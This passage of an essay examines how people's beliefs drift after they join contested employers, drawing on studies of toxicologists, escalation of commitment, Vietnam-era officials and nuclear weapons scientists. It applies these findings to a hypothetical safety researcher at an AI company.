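Much of that difference probably reflects knowledge. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), a shorter version published under Kraus's later surname, reports that the public tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous and to pay little attention to the dose. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer. Someone who compared only a chemical company's toxicologists with its neighbours might mistake the effects of a scientific education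 for drift.

Comparing toxicologists with each other largely avoids this problem. Those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general can predict effects on human health. But when asked about an animal test that had found evidence that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans.

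This reversal fits the idea that people judge evidence partly by whether they like the result, but it could also reflect expertise. Industrial toxicologists may know of particular chemicals that cause tumours in rats, at enormous doses, by a process that does not occur in people. Researchers could test these explanations by asking toxicologists from both groups to judge the same test of an unnamed chemical, randomly varying whether the result was good or bad news.

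Surveys in other countries had similar results. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of the British Toxicology Society, found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in academia. In *Intuitive toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, gender and worldview. People usually form their worldview, or general outlook on society, before their first job, so this link makes it more plausible that toxicologists with different employers already differed when they were hired.

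Lynn (1986) directly examined the role of political values. When the US workplace safety agency proposed rules on cancer-causing substances, she noticed that experts' choice of scientific assumptions seemed to go with their views on regulation, and that both seemed to depend on where they worked. She then interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists in industry, universities and government. The industry scientists tended to be more conservative and to favour assumptions that made a substance look less dangerous. This pattern could arise without employers changing anyone's mind if conservative scientists are more likely both to join companies and to doubt that chemicals are harmful.

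Research on nuclear power shows a similar gap. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 American scientists and engineers. Life scientists thought nuclear energy and nuclear waste were more dangerous than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than business consultants and those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories.

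The difference between employers did not depend on field, so it can't have arisen just because physicists tend to work in federal laboratories and biologists in universities. But two physicists can disagree about nuclear waste before either has a job, and the more worried one may be less likely to apply to a laboratory that works on it.

Staff at nuclear plants are closer to the hazard than most of these scientists. Mika Kivimäki and Raija Kalimo found in *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993) that employees of a Finnish plant thought a serious accident was less likely than the general public did. The employees had better information about the plant and more reason to want it to be safe, but the difference alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

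In the fossil fuel industry, the disputed harm is to the whole world, so an employee has little personal need to judge it correctly. In *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012), Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer analysed survey answers from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. Only 36% belonged to the group that clearly accepted that humans are causing climate change and wanted strong action against it. Members of this group were less likely than the others to work in oil and gas.

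All of these surveys questioned experts and plant staff only once. Even with a larger sample, they could not distinguish beliefs that drifted after people were hired from beliefs people already held when they joined, or from beliefs that reflect better knowledge of the hazard.

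## Why people invest more after bad news

Festinger expected dissonance after any hard choice, even one that turned out well. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after it has begun to fail, partly because one chose it. Someone who joined a contested employer to make it safer may face such a failure when the company drops a safety measure she was counting on. She can leave, or commit herself further and look for new reasons to think she is in the right place.

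### Staw's experiment and its replications

The psychologist Barry Staw named escalation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer of an invented company whose earnings were falling. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development to give to one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that another officer had already chosen it.

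The students then saw the results for the next five years. In some versions, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining. In others, the reverse had happened. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 American adults. The table shows how much of the $20 million people gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

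| Who chose the division, and how it did | Original ($ million) | Replication ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant chose it, and it did badly | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| The participant chose it, and it did well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else chose it, and it did badly | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else chose it, and it did well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

Students in Staw's study gave the most money to a failing division they had chosen themselves, $3.64 million more than other students gave to a failing division that someone else had chosen. Staw explained this as self-justification. If the division recovers, the first decision no longer looks like a mistake, so whoever made it has an extra reason to keep funding the division.

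In the replication, people gave more money to divisions that had done well, whoever had chosen them, and to divisions they had chosen themselves. The effect of having chosen a division was 0.41 standard deviations, close to the 0.49 in Staw's experiment. But this effect was at least as large after good results (a gap of $2.47 million) as after bad ones ($1.42 million), whereas self-justification should matter mainly after bad ones. The replication therefore supports a general attachment to one's own choices, like that in the experiments on posters and snacks, more than a special reaction to failure.

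Other attempts to replicate Staw's finding have had less success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found that it made no difference who had made the first decision. They left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a brief justification of their first choice, and writing one may commit people more firmly to their choice. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which people saw their own choice fail, and observed no escalation. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons on advertising and product design with 365 people and found little evidence of escalation.

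Among people who receive the same bad news, those who made the original decision sometimes invest more than those who did not. This claim is better supported than the claim that people invest more after bad news than after good, which is not generally true.

### What might cause the extra investment

People who choose a division may invest more in it after bad news because they preferred it from the start. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey made this objection in *Preference-based escalation*, and it resembles Chen and Risen's criticism of the free-choice experiments. Suppose that, even after five bad years, people who prefer the consumer division would give it $12 million, and people who prefer the industrial division would give the consumer division $6 million. Everyone who chose the consumer division prefers it, so they give it $12 million. When the experimenter makes the first choice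 instead, about half the participants prefer each division, and they give the consumer division an average of $9 million. The $3 million difference looks like self-justification, but it comes entirely from the participants' initial preferences.

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues compared the causes of escalation in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies. They found strong evidence that people persist more when they have already spent more money or time. Preferring the original option had a small effect, which they judged too weak to fully explain the effect of responsibility. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) point out in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* that, in the meta-analysis, escalation was no greater in studies where people had really made the first decision than in studies where the experimenter only told them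 to imagine they had. This is hard to explain if people escalate to justify their own earlier decisions.

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports an experiment with 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

When people seem reluctant to waste past spending, they may partly just want to finish, since a project that has used most of its budget is usually close to completion. In experiments published in 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the amount spent and the amount of work completed separately. People were much more willing to continue when most of the work was done, while the amount already spent made little difference.

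People may also invest more after bad news because, according to prospect theory, they take bigger gambles to escape a loss than to add to a gain. When Doerflinger and colleagues described the results of a card game as losses instead of gains, participants were more likely to keep betting.

Of these causes, only self-justification clearly involves a change of belief, and it is the one that the replications leave most in doubt. A gambler who doubles her stake to win back her losses may know that she will probably lose again. Someone who wants to finish a nearly complete project may think no better of it than before. Most escalation experiments record where people put their money, so they can't show whether anyone's opinion of the failing project improved.

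In three experiments, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no sign that people responsible for a failure avoid reading about it. One experiment was a larger repeat of a widely cited study that had reported such avoidance. People who had made the failed decision searched for information in much the same way as people who had not. If that is also true at work, an employee who reads all the criticism of her company could still invest more in it.

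### Supervisors who hired and bankers who lent

An employee judging the company she chose is in a similar position to a supervisor judging an employee he chose. In 1988 F. David Schoorman examined the performance ratings of 354 clerical workers in a large public organization. Compared with supervisors who had no part in hiring or promoting a worker, those who had taken part and agreed with the decision gave that worker higher ratings, and those who had taken part but been overruled gave lower ratings.

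Some of these supervisors may have been right. A supervisor who supports a good candidate after interviewing her will later rate her highly because she is good, and one who spots a bad candidate will later have reason to complain. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* describes a laboratory experiment that compared employees a manager had hired, those he had passed over but received anyway, and those assigned to him without any choice. In all four versions, managers' ratings were biased in favour of the people they had hired or against the others. This makes it more likely that Schoorman's supervisors were biased too, though it doesn't show by how much.

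Banks provide evidence about larger decisions. When a borrower stops repaying, the bank should set money aside for the loss and eventually write off the loan, admitting in its accounts that the money is gone. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested whether executives who had approved loans were slow to do this. They followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that after senior managers left, banks set more aside for bad loans and wrote more of them off.

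Bad loans can also cause managers to leave, which would produce the same association. Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoids this problem by studying Indian banks where chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Age determined when they left, so poor results cannot explain these departures. The new chief executives also set more aside for future losses, and they cut back lending.

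Even so, the departing executives may have known that the loans were bad. Admitting it would have hurt their reputations, while their successors can blame them for the losses and start from a low base that makes later years look better. Accounts record what executives are willing to admit, so a change after they leave could as easily come from their successors being more candid as from their being less biased. The bank studies do suggest that an organization hears more bad news about a decision once the people who made it have gone.

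A newcomer is not always neutral, however. *Vicarious entrapment* reports that people who feel a connection to whoever made the first decision also tend to invest more in a failing course of action. A recruit who admires a company's founders may therefore defend plans they made years before she arrived. If the safety researcher wants a second opinion on whether to stay, she would do better to ask someone with no ties to the company than the person who joined last month.

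### When persisting is sensible

Continuing to invest after bad news is often reasonable. The Long Island Lighting Company in New York expected its first nuclear plant to cost $70 million but spent more than $6 billion, and the plant never operated commercially. That loss does not prove that each decision to continue was wrong. If a plant will be worth $2 billion when finished and needs another $1 billion of work, the company should finish it even if it has already spent $5 billion, because it can't get that money back either way.

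Bad news may also be ambiguous. A research programme can have two poor years and still be the best option, and a manager who abandoned every project at the first disappointment would rarely complete anything. In Staw's scenario, a student could sensibly think the failing division needed the research money more. Quitting can also mean paying compensation for cancelled contracts or losing a team that took years to build.

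Staw's design deals with part of this objection. Students who had chosen the division and students who had not saw the same figures, so both groups faced the same ambiguity and the same cost of quitting. Those factors therefore cannot explain any difference in how much the groups invested. But the groups may still have differed in what they thought of the division to begin with. The comparison also doesn't show which group made the mistake, since people who inherit a project may give up on it too easily.

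Experimenters need a task with a correct answer to find out who was mistaken. Doerflinger and colleagues used a simplified form of poker, played against a computer for real money. A player could bet up to five times in each round, and each bet was twice the last, rising from 10 points to 160. After each bet the computer revealed another card, and the player could continue or keep the points she had left. The experimenters could calculate the chance of losing from the cards on the table, so they knew when continuing was a bad bet.

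In the first experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds, and the computer placed the early bets in half of them. With the odds taken into account, people were more likely to continue after bets they had placed themselves. In two later experiments, this remained true after the researchers allowed for whether people had liked the initial bet, which is evidence that preference doesn't explain the whole effect.

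In those later experiments, an algorithm sometimes placed the early bets using the best strategy. Players were still more likely to continue after their own bets than after the algorithm's, even though the algorithm had chosen its hands better. The researchers conclude that responsibility made people's decisions worse. However, players who were not responsible for the early bets were more likely to give up hands worth playing, so a detached observer can also err by telling someone to quit too soon.

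### A safety promise that the company weakens

Suppose the researcher joined her AI company because it had promised not to release a model until outside testers approved its safeguards. Before accepting the job, she wrote down three estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe:

- 20% if the company builds advanced AI and keeps its promise
- 21% if the company had never entered the field
- 22% if the company builds advanced AI without the promise

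So she thought the company reduced the risk by one percentage point with the promise and added one point without it. A year later, the company announces that it may release a model without approval if a competitor has already released a similar one. Her original reason for joining could then give way to a new one as follows:

1. She plays down the change. The new exception is narrow, she thinks, and the company may never use it.
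2. The company uses it. By her own figures, the company now adds a point of risk, and she has lost her reason for being there.
3. A colleague remarks that if the company fell behind, a less careful rival would take its place. She had heard this argument before she joined and was not much impressed. Now it seems important, and she raises her estimate for a world without the company from 21% to 23%.
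4. The company once again appears to reduce the risk by a point, because 22% is lower than 23%. Her estimate of the danger itself has risen from 20% to 22%, so she does not feel that she has become complacent.
5. When a friend asks why she took the job, she says that she wanted a careful company to stay in the lead. She believes this has always been her reason, much as the job seekers in Wells and Iyengar's study thought their preferences had been more stable than they were.

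Each step might seem reasonable on its own, but her original reason depended on a promise the company could visibly break. Her new reason, the argument about rivals, would be just as strong if the company abandoned the promise altogether, so weakening the promise further would not lead her to leave.

*Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which people were less inclined to continue for the sake of past investments when continuing would hurt someone else. An employee who thinks her company endangers the public should therefore find it easier to write off the years she has spent there. Once she decides that the company makes the public safer, staying no longer looks harmful, so she has one less reason to hold back.

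The new reason may still be true, even if she adopted it because she needed one. To find out, she has to say what would happen if it were false. Her 23% estimate rests on the claim that customers and staff would move to less careful rivals. She can check this the next time the company delays a release. If its customers go to a competitor whose models do clearly worse in outside safety tests, that supports the new reason. If most of them wait, or the competitor's safeguards are just as good, she had no grounds for raising her estimate from 21%.

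If she had instead told herself that she could restore the promise from inside, as officials and scientists who stayed in other contested institutions have often hoped, she would need different evidence. The company would have to change a decision after her team objected, on a matter she had named in advance and at some disadvantage to itself. Invitations to meetings and sympathetic replies from managers would not be enough, because a company could offer those without changing anything.

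Some safety researchers have resigned from AI companies after disappointments of this kind, but it can be right to wait for more evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will restore the promise within six months. Staying at a company that restores it is worth 10 to her, staying at one that doesn't is worth −6, and leaving is worth 0. If she had to decide now whether to stay for good, she should leave:

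0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.2

But if waiting six months costs her only 1, and she will leave if the company has not restored the promise by then, she should wait:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 − 1 = 2

The second calculation assumes that she really will leave. If there is an even chance that she will find another reason to stay when the time comes, waiting is worth slightly less than leaving now:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 × (−6) − 1 = −0.1

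Waiting for information is a good reason for an employee to stay only if she is more likely than not to act on what she learns. Promising herself to reconsider may not be enough. Nenkov and Gollwitzer propose that people weigh pros and cons impartially before a decision but tend to defend their choice when they weigh them afterwards, which leaves them more committed to it.

A more specific plan may work better. Doerflinger (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, had people plan to stop and deliberate at a critical moment. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, this made people less likely to stick with a failing course of action. Before starting the job, the researcher could similarly write down which change to the promise would make her reconsider, how long she would then wait, and what she would need to see by the end of that wait to stay.

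## Officials and scientists who stayed inside to exert influence

Few of the people in the studies covered so far took a job to change what the employer did. Some American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in government to change its policy, so they are the closest match to the researcher at the AI developer. The scientists who built nuclear weapons had more varied motives, but many of the first also started out of fear, in their case that Germany would get the bomb first. The evidence about both groups is testimony, much of it given decades later, and nobody recorded what these people believed when they started.

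### Doubters in the Vietnam administrations

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), he asked why officials who doubted the war had so little effect on it. Part of his answer was what he called the effectiveness trap. An official's main asset is his reputation for being effective, and he risks some of it whenever he opposes a policy his superiors favour, so he gives way now in the hope that they will listen to him on a later issue. If he resigned, he would lose all his influence at once, and an American official, unlike a minister in a parliamentary system, has no seat in the legislature to return to. Thomson had seen even rich and famous men whose place in history was secure give way for this reason.

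An official can have a good reason each time he stays silent. Suppose an objection today has a 5% chance of changing a decision but would use up his influence, and he expects a 10% chance of changing an equally important decision next year. He does better to wait. But if each year he expects a better chance later, he will keep waiting and never use his influence.

The fear of losing influence can also be realistic. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, a thesis, reports that some top scientists publicly turned against the government during the same war, and that the Nixon administration then dismantled the whole system through which scientists had advised presidents since Eisenhower.

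An official can keep quiet at work without changing his mind. He can believe the war is a disaster throughout his time in government and tell only his wife. His silence may still affect what his colleagues believe, since those who hear no objections may conclude that hardly anyone has them.

Thomson also described a "domestication of dissenters", in which the people in charge make a doubter feel at home. He admitted that he enjoyed being called the "favorite dove" of his employer at the White House. The most important case was George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, who became the administration's devil's advocate on Vietnam. At each stage of the escalation, his colleagues asked him to argue against it. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. The war continued to grow, though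 Thomson allowed that it might have grown faster if Ball had kept quiet or left before the autumn of 1966.

Ball disliked being called a devil's advocate. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he wrote that he had meant every word, and that President Johnson had used the label so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not see it as a sign of a split. If so, the role hid his beliefs from outsiders without changing them. Such an arrangement depends on the dissenter keeping his opinion, because the others need someone to state it.

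Thomson gives better evidence of changed beliefs when he describes the doubters' hopes. During 1965 and 1966, he and other doubters kept telling themselves that peace talks were about six months away, mainly because they felt the war couldn't go on. In January 1965 he took his worries about bombing North Vietnam to one of the most senior men in the administration, who told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would take power in Saigon and ask the Americans to leave before any bombing began. Both men could believe these forecasts without thinking better of the war, and expecting it to end soon made staying easier to bear. The safety researcher could likewise keep her 20% estimate while becoming too optimistic about how soon her company will change course.

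The government also had its doubters defend the war, because they were good at talking to critics. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his time on public relations, and Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He fought to add a question mark to the title and lost. The experiments with debaters suggest that this work should have made him more favourable to the war. His essay contains no sign of that, but he wrote it after leaving for a university, and any change in his views may have reversed by then, as most of the demoted foremen's opinions had when Lieberman questioned them again.

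Thomson thought the men who had made the main decisions were harder to persuade because each further decision gave them more to repudiate, a form of escalation of commitment. Officials who knew Vietnam well tended to be pessimistic. As the war became more important, "can-do guys" who were loyal and energetic replaced them. That would have made the government's average view more hopeful even if no one's view had changed.

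### Hirschman on why insiders put off leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman used Thomson's essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organization they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He thought an official dissenter like Ball loses power because everyone knows in advance what he will say and can discount it. Voice works better when the speaker might leave, so a dissenter who will clearly never resign has given up his best means of pressure.

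Hirschman's explanation of why people delay leaving starts from the fact that some organizations still affect them after they leave. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a customer who stops buying a bad car no longer has to drive one. If the official believes that policy will get worse without him, resigning seems to harm him as well as everyone else.

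Believing that they can reduce harm from inside can give people more reason to stay as an organization becomes more dangerous. Suppose an employee believes that her presence prevents 1% of the harm her employer does, and that the burden on her conscience from taking part is 0.3, measured in the same units. If the employer does 10 units of harm, she prevents 0.1 by staying, so she should leave. If the harm rises to 50 units, she prevents 0.5 and should stay. Hirschman saw that this reasoning makes an excellent excuse, but he granted that it can be right, because when a powerful state is on a dangerous course, it matters that some sensible officials are still inside when the crisis comes.

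The calculation assumes that her influence stays the same as the employer gets worse. If an employer that does 50 units of harm also listens to her half as much, she prevents only 0.25 units and should leave after all. A person in this position therefore has a motive to overestimate her influence. She can do so without lowering her estimate of the danger, and believing the danger is high makes her feel more needed.

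Hirschman also considered people who had endured a lot to join an organization, such as a hard initiation. He expected them to deny at first that anything was wrong and then, once they no longer could, to protest more vigorously than people who had joined easily. He and two psychologists designed an experiment to test this hypothesis. If he was right, surveys in a recruit's first years could show her beliefs moving toward her employer's shortly before she became one of its most determined critics.

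### Los Alamos after the German threat had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists who helped build the first atomic bombs. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, describes how he came to leave. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. He asked permission to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

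Even Rotblat had hesitated. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying that he could see from the beginning that his reason for being there did not really justify it. He had carried on unhappily in case the Germans found a shortcut. But his reason depended on a fact about Germany that he could eventually learn, and once he learned it, the reason no longer held.

Rotblat wondered why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others would wait until the end of the war with Japan, because they accepted that the bomb would save American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together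 were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

People can stay out of curiosity or fear for their careers without changing their view of the danger. The argument about American lives may have been a good one, but it differs from those reasons because it replaced the purpose these scientists had come for, which had disappeared.

Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, stayed. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (Word and Silence, 2019) quotes him as saying he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, given everything he believed "before, during, and after the war". He said it was "as though we had been programmed" and that he did not know of anyone who had left or even suggested leaving.

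Rotblat had left several months before the German surrender, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons, and his official excuse was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Wilson may therefore have missed the one example that could have prompted him to reconsider. If employees leaving an AI company sign agreements not to criticize it, those who remain could miss similar prompts to reconsider, whatever their colleagues' reasons for going.

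Richard Feynman, then a young theorist, gave a similar account of himself. He remembered finding Wilson moping while everyone else celebrated the bomb's success. In the version on Quotewise, a quotation site, Feynman explained that people start for a good reason, then work hard and enjoy it, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop". In a 1981 BBC interview, he said that Germany's defeat had not led him to reconsider at all, and he called that failure immoral.

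If Wilson and Feynman remembered correctly, they had stopped thinking about their beliefs but hadn't changed them. A survey in the summer of 1945 might have found their opinions on war and weapons unchanged, because being asked would have made them think about the subject. Similarly, if the safety researcher gives the same 20% estimate every year, that is weak evidence that the estimate still affects what she does.

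Their memories may be too simple, though. In *American Prometheus* (2005), their biography of Robert Oppenheimer, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin describe how Wilson himself called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss what the bomb would mean for civilization. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, came and argued that they should finish the bomb because the world needed to know about it before the new United Nations began its work. This persuaded Wilson. On this evidence he did reconsider, and Oppenheimer gave him a new reason to continue, which was that finishing the bomb would make the world safer. Wilson's beliefs moved toward his employer's view, though it is hard to judge whether they moved further than the argument justified.

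Some of the scientists had second thoughts soon after the work ended. In the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls that his first reaction to the use of the bomb was fulfilment and his second was shock at what they had done. But people looking back after Hiroshima may find it easier to say they never thought about the bomb's use than to say they thought about it and approved. Rotblat was harder on himself than he needed to be, writing that he could not guarantee he would behave differently another time.

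### How weapons scientists at Livermore came to see their work as ethical

In the 1980s Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned for a nuclear weapons freeze, moved to Livermore, California, to study the people who designed the weapons. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes how a laboratory turns newcomers into weapons scientists. He had no security clearance and could enter only the cafeteria, as he explains in a later talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* So he shared houses with employees, went to their churches and joined the laboratory's sports leagues. He recorded more than 100 interviews about people's lives, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002).

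Gusterson expected to meet right-wing Republicans, but more of the scientists he met were liberal than conservative, and some had marched against the Vietnam War. When he asked why they had accepted the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he describes a former antiwar protester who finished his doctorate when jobs for physicists were scarce. The man reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war. He seems to have reached this view before he started, in which case daily life at the laboratory can't have caused it. He may have thought the question through, or needed a reason to take the best job available.

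New staff had to pass a security investigation, after which they could not discuss their work with outsiders, including their spouses. This meant they could not talk about it with many of the people who might have argued with them. In a passage quoted in Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson argues that secrecy also made the scientists feel part of an isolated elite and strengthened their loyalty.

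The scientists rarely discussed ethics together at work. They repeatedly told Gusterson that they thought about the morality of what they did but that their colleagues didn't. Most of them must have been wrong about their colleagues. A newcomer with doubts would easily have believed he was the only one.

Nuclear tests then gave the designers confidence. A designer might spend 18 months preparing for an explosion that was over in an instant, and when the bomb performed as he had predicted, he felt in control of it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), Gusterson believed that this confidence in the bombs extended to the system of deterrence. That step has little logic behind it, because a test that confirms a designer's physics reveals nothing about how frightened leaders will behave in a crisis.

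Most of the scientists were sure that nobody would ever use their weapons. They had some evidence, since each year without a war between the superpowers did make deterrence look more reliable. Suppose a scientist in 1945 had thought it equally likely that the risk of nuclear war was 0.1% a year or 2% a year. The chance of 45 years without one is 95.6% in the first case and 40.3% in the second. By 1990 he should have thought the lower risk more likely:

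0.956 ÷ (0.956 + 0.403) = 70%

But there would still have been a 30% chance that the higher risk was the true one, and he should have put the chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years at about 22%. Decades of peace justified some reassurance, but not the certainty Gusterson heard.

Article 6 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. Gusterson told the physician and antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that most people he met at the weapons laboratories around 1990 had not heard of it. One highly educated warhead designer flatly denied that the United States had any such commitment, so Gusterson posted him a copy of the treaty. The mistake was convenient for someone in his job, but few other Americans knew about Article 6 at the time, so his job may not have caused it.

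The main objection to Gusterson's study is that he met mostly people who had stayed. He also found them through referrals, beginning with five colleagues named by the first scientist he interviewed. If a quarter of the staff were uneasy about their work and colleagues were half as likely to suggest them as other staff, only one in seven of the people he met would have been uneasy. He also had to rely on people's memories of what they had thought when they arrived. His study therefore shows how staff justified their work and what kept those justifications in place, but not how many had once thought otherwise.

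The book's accounts of people who left support different conclusions. One scientist stopped working on weapons after an above-ground test frightened him so badly that he wet himself. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, is quoted from the book by Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization. He thought that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and hadn't thought much about whether it was moral. If King was right, many of them had no firm belief that could have changed.

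Gusterson's case is better evidence about feelings. He arrived afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about nuclear war. Over the years he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb, and the dreams stopped. He had no laboratory salary and no weapons career to justify, so long and friendly contact was probably enough to reduce his fear. His judgement changed much less. He went on criticizing American nuclear policy, and in his talk he still asked whether people could trust the missiles to stay in their silos.

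Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). One of the staff, an engineer quoted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*, had worried a little at first because her work could kill people. Then she decided that someone had to do it and that she would do it properly. She remembered thinking even then, "This is a cop-out." She no longer saw a conflict with her Christian principles, but added that perhaps she didn't think about them very deeply.

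Rosenthal also asked people how much of their work concerned nuclear weapons. In one small group at Sandia that tested materials with shock waves, the technician said about three-quarters, a newly hired scientist said about 5%, and an older colleague insisted that it was all basic research. They worked on the same projects, so inside knowledge can't easily explain the difference, although they may have meant different things by weapons work. Another Sandia engineer acknowledged that he worked on weapons but said he could make other people feel better by telling them that most of his components made the weapons safer. Someone who does safety research at an AI company could make a similar claim, which might be true of the research but not of the company.

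A few weapons scientists changed their minds completely, sometimes twice. Theodore Taylor mildly opposed developing nuclear weapons for four years after Hiroshima. He then took a job at Los Alamos and spent 16 years enthusiastically designing and promoting them, before turning to disarmament in the mid-1960s. Taylor had not joined to restrain the laboratory, but his first reversal is consistent with belief drift, and his second shows that such a change need not be permanent.

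### Insiders who kept their commitments

The management scholars Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described people who resist this kind of change in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995). A tempered radical is committed both to her organization and to a cause at odds with its culture. Examples include a feminist executive in a company run by men and a black professional in a mostly white firm. Meyerson and Scully, feminists teaching in business schools, considered themselves tempered radicals.

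They thought tempered radicals could keep both commitments under certain conditions. A tempered radical stays ambivalent, holding both commitments at full strength rather than settling for a weak compromise. She keeps close ties with people outside the organization who share her cause and will notice if she starts to abandon it. She learns to speak the organization's language without giving up her own. She also acts on her beliefs in small ways all the time, such as getting an unfair hiring rule changed, so that they remain part of her working life.

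Meyerson and Scully also warned against waiting. Many people plan to fit in until tenure or a partnership makes it safe to speak up. By then they may have grown used to the organization's way of seeing things and no longer want to. This change goes further than Thomson's effectiveness trap, in which the official stays silent but still knows what he would like to say.

Their paper draws on interviews, other scholars' work and their own experience. It has the opposite problem to Gusterson's, because someone who gave up her cause after five years would no longer count as a tempered radical. The paper can therefore show that some insiders keep their commitments, but not what share do.

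The causes that Meyerson and Scully wrote about were also easier to hold on to than a probability. A woman in a company run by men is reminded of her cause every week, and it is part of who she is, but nothing in an ordinary week at an AI developer reminds the researcher that her original estimate was 20%. She would probably have to arrange reminders herself, for instance by regularly meeting friends outside the industry who know that estimate and her reasons for it. Rotblat had something similar at Los Alamos. The physicist Niels Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race that Bohr feared would follow the war.

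## Whether owning shares changes beliefs

The weapons laboratories paid their scientists a salary, whereas frontier AI developers also pay their staff in shares. A safety researcher therefore gains money if her company succeeds and may lose money if her findings delay a product. A survey of ordinary shareholders couldn't show whether owning shares changes beliefs, because people tend to buy shares in companies they already think well of. Economists have avoided that problem by giving people shares at random.

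### Israeli voters who received shares before an election

In *Valuing Peace* (2018), Jha and Shayo studied 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters around the general election of March 2015. About six weeks before the vote, they gave a randomly chosen group financial assets worth about $50 or $100, which tracked the prices of real Israeli or Palestinian shares and share indices. Participants could buy or sell part of their holding each week for up to seven weeks, and they had incentives to follow its performance. They received no political messages. Participants answered political questions in separate surveys that they did not connect with the investments, so they had little reason to say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

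Israeli politics is divided mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. The right mostly favours the status quo, while the left wants to restart peace talks. In the control group, which received no assets, 36% voted for the right and 25% for the left. Receiving assets lowered the right's vote share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6.

Earlier moves toward peace had raised both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so Jha and Shayo tested whether self-interest explained the shift in votes. They required a randomly chosen group to cash out before election day. People in this group no longer stood to gain from a rise in prices, but their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held assets. Assets worth $50 also had almost as much effect as assets worth $100.

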